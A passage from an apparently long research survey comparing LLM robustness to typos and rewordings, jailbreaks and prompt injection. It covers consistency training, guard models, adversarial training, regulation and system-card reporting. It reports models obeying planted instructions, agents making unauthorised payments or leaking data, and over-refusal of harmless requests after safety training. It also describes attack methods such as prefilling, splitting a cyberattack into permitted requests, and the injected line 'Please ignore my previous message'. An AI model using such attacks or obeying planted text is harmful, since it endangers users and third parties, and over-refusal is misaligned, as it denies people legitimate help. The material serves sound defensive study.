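Comparing models of different sizes within a family keeps the developer and much of the training the same. The scores below are also from *aiXamine*, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Family | Size | Altered language tasks | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 36.2 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 56.9 | 55.4 |
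| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 67.6 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 67.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 65.1 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 | 69.2 | 99.2 |

Larger models did better on altered language tasks in all three families. At resisting jailbreaks, the larger Llama models did worse, the Gemma models changed little with size, and the Qwen models improved sharply up to 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. The smallest Llama models may have scored high partly because they failed to understand disguised requests, as with Ministral-8B in the tests by Hong and colleagues.

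The benefit of more training data may also depend on the type of attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters against 12 attacks. For 61% of the models, the average attack success rate was above 40%. Vulnerability was more closely related to training details than to model size. Models trained on a larger corpus were better at resisting simple attacks but not advanced ones.

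The models trained only on example replies were also, in most cases, 10% to 40% more robust than those that had gone through a final stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. This is a comparison of finished models, so other differences in their training could account for some of the gap. Comparisons between releases need the same caution. GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests than its predecessor did, but a new release brings new safety training as well as greater capability.

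A model's other behaviour can predict its jailbreak resistance. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent the same prompts to 79 models and turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then estimated a new model's attack success rate from the rates of the five models whose replies were most similar to its own. Prompts labelled as harmless predicted the rates about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts.

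However, those harmless prompts came from a collection of jailbreak attempts, so they may resemble attacks more than everyday questions do. The strongest result also depends mostly on direct testing. With 50 prompts, about 2% of the full set, a combined method scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get about 0.25. But the method gave 84% of the weight to a model's measured failures on those 50 prompts and 16% to its similarity to other models.

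Models that give similar replies tend to be similarly vulnerable, probably because they share training data, methods or developers. Comparing replies is therefore useful for deciding which models to test first, but it can't show that a weakness with ordinary prompts causes the weakness to jailbreaks. It can predict how often a model will fail, but not which prompts it will fail on. Chang and colleagues found that those prompts can change with every new pretraining run.

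### Training a model to ignore what was added

Of the remedies, consistency training treats altered questions and jailbreaks most alike. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied it to both problems in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). The sycophancy tests are a kind of altered-question test, because the user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question but the correct answer stays the same.

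1. Take a plain prompt that the model handles well, such as a harmful request that it refuses, and add misleading text to make an altered version.
2. Record the model's own reply to the plain prompt.
3. Train the model to give that reply to the altered prompt.

A second version trains the model's internal state instead of its reply. It minimises the average of

‖h(altered) − h₀(plain)‖²

over the model's layers and over the words with which both prompts end. Here h is the internal state of the model in training, and h₀ is that of the original model. Before any training, Irpan and colleagues tried copying the internal states for the plain question into a run on the altered one. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, this raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%. Liu and Chu's experiment with reworded prompts, which also forced internal states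 to be equal, pointed the same way.

The table shows results for two larger models, in percent. The first two rows come from models trained against sycophancy, and the last three from separate copies trained against jailbreaks.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash: before | Reply training | Internal training | Gemma 3 27B: before | Reply training | Internal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion resisted | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
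| Accuracy on plain MMLU questions | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |

Reply training nearly eliminated the tested jailbreaks in Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which imitate the style of attacks. The tests used only 86 XSTest and 105 WildJailbreak requests, so small differences in the last two rows mean little. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training, which is standard practice, would reduce the problem. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

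The two versions also changed the models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, both reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, but reply training moved the internal states for plain and altered questions further apart, while internal training barely improved the model's ability to reproduce its plain-prompt replies. Different internal changes can therefore reduce the same failure, and a training method that reduces two failures is weak evidence that they share a cause.

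Irpan and colleagues trained separate copies of the models for sycophancy and jailbreaks, so they did not test whether fixing one problem fixes the other. They used MMLU to measure general knowledge after jailbreak training. Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7%, slightly above its original 81.4%, while Gemini scored 85.4%, about five points below the 90.3% that the untrained model scored in the sycophancy experiments.

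Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found a larger loss in one case of reply training, of 28 points on a mathematics benchmark. They argue that the method leads models to memorise the wording of the training examples. In their alternative, the model writes its own reply to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives only the plain prompt, then computes the probability of each token in that reply, and training moves the model's probabilities closer to the copy's.

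On average, the models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after reply training and 8.1% after the new method. Han and colleagues also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, and the models trained with the new method still resisted about 99% of the attacks. For reply training, 87% is the rate of successful defence in the abstract but the rate of successful attack in the introduction, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

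### A direct test of transfer

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested whether training a model against one problem affects how it handles others. They trained copies of Gemma 3 27B against one problem each and measured every copy on four: sycophancy, jailbreaks, frustration and prefilling. In the frustration test, a user keeps rejecting the model's answers and a judge rates from 0 to 10 how distressed the replies sound. Prefilling is a type of jailbreak in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

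| Trained against | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Extra compliance from prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, which Gautam and colleagues present as positive transfer. But the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks on this model didn't fall (it went from 49% to 51%), so better jailbreak resistance can't explain the drop in sycophancy. The training may have taught the model to give less weight to surrounding text in general, without making it refuse more often.

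Training against sycophancy almost eliminated it but barely changed how often ordinary jailbreaks succeeded, though it made prefilling less effective. Training against frustration raised jailbreak success to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. They think training against one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, and does harm when they need opposite corrections.

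This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it comes from one model, with one trained copy per row. The copy trained against sycophancy also received a different version of consistency training from the other two, which could explain some of the differences between rows. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a warning from earlier research that consistency training can worsen misbehaviour already present in a model. A model that sometimes complies with an unaltered harmful request could learn to comply with the altered versions too. To avoid this, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused.

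None of these experiments used typos or reworded instructions, and research on those changes has mostly measured other outcomes. The training methods in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* were meant to keep answers stable across templates. Klerings and colleagues used varied grammar in safety training, which made refusals more consistent and left scores on ordinary benchmarks about the same.

### Paraphrase training for safety classifiers

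Guard models, the separate classifiers that many chatbots use to check whether a reply is safe, are also sensitive to wording. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one guard model rated the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe, but rated "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41% likely to be safe.

They tested six guard models and then retrained them without any human labels.

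1. A language model paraphrases a chatbot's reply several times and discards versions that have changed in meaning.
2. The guard model gives each remaining version a probability of being safe.
3. The training program combines these probabilities into one target.
4. Training moves the guard model's rating of every version towards the target.

The choice of target matters because a guard model that called everything safe would be perfectly consistent. Using the average rating as the target cut the number of changed verdicts but also lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos instead base the target on how the ratings are spread. If most are low and a few are much higher, the target is the 25th percentile, so a few favourable paraphrases can't make a doubtful reply look safe. If a few are much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile.

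With this target, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian. Both classifiers also became about two percentage points more accurate on a set of replies that humans had labeled for safety.

Pinneri and Louizos also report that the gains carried over to styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk, but the detailed results are more mixed. Among replies that Llama Guard had confidently rated unsafe, the share with at least one changed verdict fell from 58% to 37%. Among replies confidently rated safe, that share rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian. A system may block safe replies that receive an unsafe verdict, so in unfamiliar styles the training could increase the guard-model equivalent of over-refusal.

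The method paraphrases the chatbot's replies, not the user's prompts. It may catch an unusually worded harmful reply, but it does not make the chatbot harder to jailbreak. Pinneri and Louizos regard resistance to natural variation as a precondition for resisting deliberate attacks. That is plausible, but their accuracy test used ordinary replies and left out jailbreak benchmarks because those lacked the labels they needed.

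### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, each paired with the correct response, which for a jailbreak is a safe reply. When Wang and colleagues tested it on small models, it improved resistance to attacks similar to those in the training data but generalised poorly to attacks spread over several messages, such as Crescendo. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system also generalised poorly to attacks unlike those in its training data. If adversarial training often fails to carry over from one jailbreak to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to typos.

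Irpan and colleagues found that training a model to resist jailbreaks can also make it refuse more harmless requests. One of their comparison methods, a simple form of adversarial training, trained a model to answer jailbreak prompts with refusals written by an older model. In Gemma 3 27B, this reduced jailbreak success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 6.1%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 69.9%. Reply training, in which the refusals came from the model itself, reduced jailbreak success only to 11.0%, but the model still answered 89.4% of the harmless requests.

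### Longer reasoning

Unlike the other remedies, longer reasoning requires no new training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned under a range of attacks. The tests included harmful requests as well as tasks with correct answers. More reasoning generally made the models more robust, and in many cases the share of successful attacks approached zero, though there were important exceptions.

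This is evidence about change within a model, because the parameters stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning varied. It shows that one intervention can help in both lines of work, but the original failures may still have had different causes, since extra time to check an answer could help with many unrelated mistakes.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more inference-time compute also makes smaller open models such as Qwen3 more robust. But under a threat model where the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

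*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust. Its explanation is that the more closely the parts of an attack resemble the training data, the better a model can use its reasoning to follow safety instructions. If so, adversarial training and longer reasoning complement each other, and longer reasoning alone does little for a model that starts with little robustness.

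Step-by-step reasoning has helped less with ordinary alterations. It recovered little of the performance Claude lost in Brittlebench, and it did not help with irrelevant conditions in the arithmetic tests by Mu and colleagues. Its effect on over-refusal needs to be tested separately.

### The precedent from image recognition

In image recognition, average-case and worst-case robustness are mathematically linked. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier makes mistakes on randomly noisy pictures, some mistakes must lie close to typical noisy pictures, where an attacker can look for them.

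Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ is added independently to every number in an image, and a share μ of the noisy copies get the wrong label. Think of all possible images as points in a space with one dimension per number. If a flat boundary separates the correctly classified points from the errors, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.23. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the noise itself moves the image a distance of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. The nearest error is more than 160 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

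Random noise seldom reaches this error because it is spread over all 150,528 dimensions, whereas an attacker can move straight towards the boundary. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million would only double the distance, to about 0.48.

Real boundaries are not flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of any shape. For a given error rate below one half, it implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within the distance d of an error. A classifier can therefore be robust to small attacks around noisy images only if it rarely fails under random noise. But a low error rate under noise does not guarantee safety from attack, because a thin region of errors could lie very close to the original image.

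The proof does not carry over to text because it depends on a particular kind of random noise and on straight-line distance, and text has no direct equivalent of either. A typo changes one character, and there is no character halfway between "a" and "b". The number of edits could serve as a distance, but a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request, so the successful version need not be near the original. A model converts text into lists of numbers, and the theorem would apply to noise added to those, but most of the resulting lists would not correspond to any text a user could type.

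Altered-question tests and jailbreak tests also count different errors, whereas in the image argument noise and attacks both lead to the same kind of error, a wrong label for the same picture. A theorem about typos in geography questions would apply only to wrong answers to those questions, not to jailbreaks. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, covers image perturbations, distribution shift and jailbreaks in three separate parts, with different algorithms for each.

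The closest counterpart for text is Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare failures. It relies on an observed statistical pattern rather than a geometric proof, and a forecast for one behaviour gives no estimate for another.

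## The case for keeping the lines apart and the case for joining them

One reason to study the three lines separately is that fixing one kind of failure through training often leaves the others unchanged and sometimes makes them worse. The lines also differ in who gets hurt, who chooses the change to the input, and how a tester recognises a failure.

A wrong answer mostly harms the person who asked, while a successful jailbreak can harm people who never used the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 grades jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the method. Such a scale has no obvious use in testing how a model handles misspellings. But serious harm isn't limited to jailbreaks, and not every jailbreak is serious. A misspelled drug name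 that leads to the wrong dose could kill a patient, and some jailbreaks produce only information available in any library. This is an argument for weighting failures by their consequences, which researchers could do in all three lines.

The second reason for keeping the lines apart is that users make typos without knowing a model's weaknesses, so an average over many typos is a reasonable forecast of what they will experience. Attackers keep whatever works, so an average understates the danger they pose. But both kinds of people can produce the same wording. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which a simple change of tense or tone got harmful requests past most leading models of the time, and an ordinary user might make the same change without meaning to deceive. A person's intentions affect how often a wording turns up, and so whether to report an average or a worst case, but not how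 the model responds to that wording.

Measures of success also differ, since an answer to a geography question can be checked against a key, while a refusal needs a judge. But the difference is one of degree, because long written answers also need a judge and a program can check some attacks. For example, in one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker must use the model to achieve a concrete goal on an isolated computer, and a program checks whether it succeeded.

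### A worst-case formula and the argument for narrow problems

The need for narrow, measurable problems is the main theme of the position paper by Schwinn and colleagues. They start from a general formula for worst-case robustness:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x).

Here x is the original input, f is the model, and C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the tester allows. The function d measures how far apart two outputs are, so δ* is the largest change in output that any allowed alteration can cause. Suppose x asks for the capital of Australia, C(x) contains every version of x with one typo, and d is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they differ. Then δ* is 1 if even one typo changes the answer.

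Calculating δ* exactly is impractical for most real models, so researchers try to bound it. An attack that finds a damaging input shows that δ* is at least as large as the change it caused. A certificate is a mathematical proof that δ* is no larger than some value. A failed attack establishes neither bound, because even after 500 altered inputs have done no damage, the next one might. Certificates scaled poorly even in image recognition, so research on language models depends on attacks, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

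The formula can describe all three lines. C(x) could be a set of typos, a set of prompt templates or every possible rewriting of a request, and replacing the maximum with an average would give an average-case score. But the formula measures only change, so a model that fully helped with every harmful request, however worded, could have a δ* near zero and count as very robust. To call this a failure, a tester must first decide what the model should have done, which is a question of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

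For this reason Schwinn and colleagues describe alignment and robustness as entangled in jailbreak research. In their example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, but not every developer trains its models to avoid it. A model without such training reproduces the text when asked plainly, so a design choice lowers its robustness score. Altered-question tests have the same problem in principle, since a model that always chose option B would never change its answer, but researchers can check those answers against the answer key.

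In image recognition, the correct label was usually clear, and researchers could check whether an attack was working. An attack with no limit on changes should always succeed, so if a defence survived one, the test was probably faulty. On language models, even unlimited attacks often failed without a lot of manual work, so this check doesn't help there. Even with clear labels and a way to check attacks, image researchers published more than 50 defences that adaptive attacks broke.

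Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would correct language-model research in the same way, because repeating the tests costs so much. They were too pessimistic in at least one case, since Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences later in 2025.

They propose studying smaller problems. A test could cover a single harm, such as the use of slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Another test could use a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger, and check whether an attack extracts the key. A program can check the result, and the trigger guarantees that a successful attack exists. They also recommend that academics concentrate on open models and shared leaderboards, and that companies keep fixed versions of closed models available for research.

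The paper includes objections to its own position. Commercial systems surround a model with filters and monitoring, which a simplified test leaves out. Image defences that withstood tiny changes to pixels failed against changes of colour or weather. Automated attacks missed the jailbreaks that use tense and tone, which people later found by studying real models. Models also improve so quickly that a solution to a small problem may soon be obsolete.

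The argument for studying small problems is convincing, but it doesn't justify dividing the research into these three lines, because by the same standard jailbreak research as a whole is already too broad. A narrow test can also serve all three lines. The secret-key test would work with typos, fifty ordinary paraphrases or a determined attacker, and the same program could check every reply.

### What joining would fix

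One argument for joining the lines is that they duplicate each other's methods. In their review of 272 studies, Hong and colleagues list altered characters, synonyms and translation among jailbreaking techniques. Researchers studying altered questions were using typos and synonyms before chat assistants existed. Researchers studying instruction wording and those studying jailbreaks also learned separately that scoring can create an apparent effect. But researchers can share tools and lessons without sharing a score, so duplication is a fairly weak argument for a full merger.

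Safety scores that ignore wording are a more serious problem. Hong and colleagues argue that an attack success rate applies only to a full configuration, ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩, which stands for the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. The wording of the requests has no separate term and is included in S. If each request has only one wording, the usual margin of error accounts for the choice of requests but not for how the result would change with different phrasing. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful replies more than doubled when a request was counted as a failure if any of five wordings produced a harmful reply.

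Defences can also depend on wording. Hong and colleagues note that the effect of a safety instruction added to the prompt is highly sensitive to its exact phrasing. Jailbreak researchers already try far more wordings than anyone else, which a supporter of separation could cite in reply. But they look for wordings that succeed, so their searches don't provide an estimate of how often ordinary phrasing changes a refusal.

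Testing within only one line of work can also miss damage in another. Consistency training against jailbreaks made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more harmless requests, and training Gemma 3 to stay calm made jailbreaks more successful. Joint testing would catch such side effects, but that is no reason to use a single defence for everything. Schwinn and colleagues point to strong results from classifiers that screen inputs and outputs for harmful content, but there is no reason to expect such a classifier to help a model answer a misspelled geography question.

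### Failures that fit none of the lines

Some attacks make a model useless without making it harmful. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for a short text that would spoil a model's replies to harmless requests of any kind. Using ordinary instructions, they measured how much each candidate text reduced the probability of the token that would normally begin the model's reply, then kept one text for each model. The search did not use the test questions or their scores.

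Adding these texts lowered scores by an average of 40.2 points across four open models and nine benchmarks, with drops in 35 of the 36 model-benchmark pairs. A pool of typos, rewordings and punctuation changes lowered scores by only 6.5 points, even though the researchers picked the most damaging change for each model and benchmark. Texts made with the jailbreak attack GCG lowered scores by 24.3 points, but four other automated attack methods lowered them by less than four points or not at all.

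This attack uses a search like those in jailbreak research, but its tasks and scores come from ordinary accuracy tests, so a judge of harmful content would record no failure. Part of the drop in scores may also come from models legitimately following instructions. Hand-written additions, such as requests for a different format or a longer answer, lowered scores by 12.1 points, and a model that follows such a request is arguably doing what its prompt says.

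Prompt injection is even harder to assign to one line of work. An attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email it has to summarise. The user's request is harmless, and the hidden instruction may look harmless too, since forwarding a message is a normal task. The model should ignore the instruction because of where it came from. The hidden instruction resembles the distractor sentences that Jia and Liang added to paragraphs, since neither should affect the answer, but it is a command and its author is hostile.

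OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions and "indirect" when the instructions are in outside material. The direct kind overlaps with jailbreaking. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own test, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. On 1,810 attacks chosen by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures from the two tests don't conflict, because the tests used different attacks and the second allowed repeated tries.

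An agent, a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, can face every kind of change at once. Suppose a company tells an agent to "settle the outstanding invoices". The instruction is unclear about whether to include disputed invoices, two suppliers have nearly identical names, and a fraudster has planted a command in one of the files. If the agent pays the wrong account, the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which of these caused the mistake.

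OpenAI ran workplace tests with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, in which every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. When the prompt included a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy made a large difference to the older model, but it changed the prompt's content as well as its wording. The published rates group failures by the damage done, so they don't separate misunderstood instructions from confusion between similar resources.

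An attacker can also avoid sending any request that the model ought to refuse. The testing company Trajectory Labs reported to Anthropic 11 possible breaches of Fable 5.1's safeguards. In ten of them, the testers had split a cyberattack into small requests, each defensive or educational and within Anthropic's policy. Four of the ten sessions produced a working attack, always with help from a second, less capable model. Each of Fable 5.1's answers was permitted, so a test that scores each reply separately would find nothing wrong.

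### Laws, standards and system cards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act separates problems by cause, covering faults in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and the word "performance" allows it to cover attacks on usefulness. In prompt injection, the same text can fall under either paragraph depending on the writer's intent. If an AI assistant obeys the line "Please ignore my previous message" in an email, the problem belongs under paragraph 4 if the line was meant for a human colleague, but under paragraph 5 if a fraudster wrote it to mislead the assistant. It is also unclear whether a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot counts as an unauthorised third party.

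The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar division. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework discusses robustness, described as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, under the heading "valid and reliable", and has a separate heading for "secure and resilient". NIST's 2025 terminology for adversarial machine learning covers only deliberate attacks. It classifies attacks on generative AI by whether the attacker aims to disrupt the service, corrupt its outputs, extract private information or enable misuse. Jailbreaks mainly belong to the last category and usefulness attacks to the first two, while prompt injection can serve several goals. This scheme handles borderline attacks better than the three research lines do, but it doesn't cover accidental changes such as typos.

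In system cards, "robustness" usually means resistance to attack. Anthropic defines adversarial robustness as how well a system's safeguards resist deliberate attempts to get around them, and OpenAI's "Robustness" chapter covers only jailbreaks and prompt injection. The table shows where two system cards from September 2026 put each subject.

| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
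|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Robustness | Cyber, under safeguards testing |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Model safety | Safeguards and harmlessness |
| Prompt injection | Robustness | Agentic safety |
| Ordinary typos and rewordings | Not in the robustness chapter | No section of their own |

Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers harmful requests and prompt injection in separate chapters. The Fable 5.2 card, from a year later, keeps the same division, according to Mowshowitz's list of its contents.

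Tests don't always appear under the heading that fits their structure. In one of OpenAI's experiments, an agent on a browsing task found a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test closely resembles indirect prompt injection, but it appears in the alignment chapter as unintended communication between agents.

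These scores do include some variation in surface form, but the published results show little of it. Anthropic tests harmful requests in seven languages and publishes a single rate for all of them. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time. If each language had the same number of requests, the rate could have been 94.67% in every language, or 97.1% in six and 80.1% in the seventh.

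The card reports separate results with and without the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5.1 without the prompt (96.34% against 94.67%) but lower with it (98.54% against 99.53%). The prompt contains safety instructions, so adding it changes more than the phrasing. Still, the results show that a safety ranking, like an accuracy ranking, can depend on text the user didn't write.

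### Three ways to report the results

Researchers usually publish a separate score for each line of work, from its own test set. This requires no coordination, and nobody has to weigh a wrong answer against a dangerous one. But if the accuracy test uses typos and the refusal test uses translations, nobody can tell whether typos affect refusals or translation affects accuracy.

A single combined score is the easiest to read and takes almost no extra work once the tests are complete, but it hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. The overall score in *aiXamine* averages nine groups of tests, including privacy and code security. Gemma 4 31B and a Claude 4.5 model both scored 80.0 overall, but Claude did better at resisting jailbreaks (98.5 to Gemma's 73.6) and Gemma did better on altered language tasks (75.2 to Claude's 61.6).

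A combined score also requires someone to choose the weights. *aiXamine* compares six sets of weights for different users, such as a healthcare provider and a company that needs a coding assistant. Among the 15 leading models, the top model changed in four of the six. Switching between sets reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average, and GPT-4o's rank varied by 13 places. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the broad groups of stronger and weaker models stayed fairly stable. A combined score can therefore support a rough shortlist, but it is a poor guide to choosing between models with similar scores.

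A third practice would keep the scores separate but apply the same set of changes to every kind of item. For factual questions, harmful requests and harmless requests alike, the tester might add typos, translate the text, turn commands into questions and change the system prompt. The invented results below show what this could reveal.

| Version | Questions answered correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
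|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 96% | 95% | 93.7% |
| With typos | 84% | 97% | 80% | 87.0% |
| With a tutor's system prompt | 89% | 85% | 96% | 90.0% |

Separate tests of the original wording would produce only the first row, where the model looks good at everything. Using the same wordings across the tests shows that typos make the model refuse harmless requests and that the tutor's system prompt weakens its refusals of harmful ones. Averaging the results would make typos look like the bigger problem, but a company building a tutor should worry more about the system prompt.

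Zhou and colleagues have already done part of this. They reworded harmful and harmless requests by the same methods but didn't include questions that test accuracy. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ten versions of 1,000 items require 10,000 replies from each model, and people or programs have to check that every version keeps the original meaning and then judge the replies. Fewer versions may be enough, because three of the five that Zhou and colleagues used exposed most of the failures.

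A fixed list of wordings can't replace an attacker who adapts to the model's replies, so jailbreak searches would have to continue separately. Some changes also make sense in only one line of research, such as new numbers in an arithmetic problem, which have no counterpart in a harmful request. Published wordings could also end up in training data, so testers would need to replace some of them regularly, which would make new scores harder to compare with old ones.
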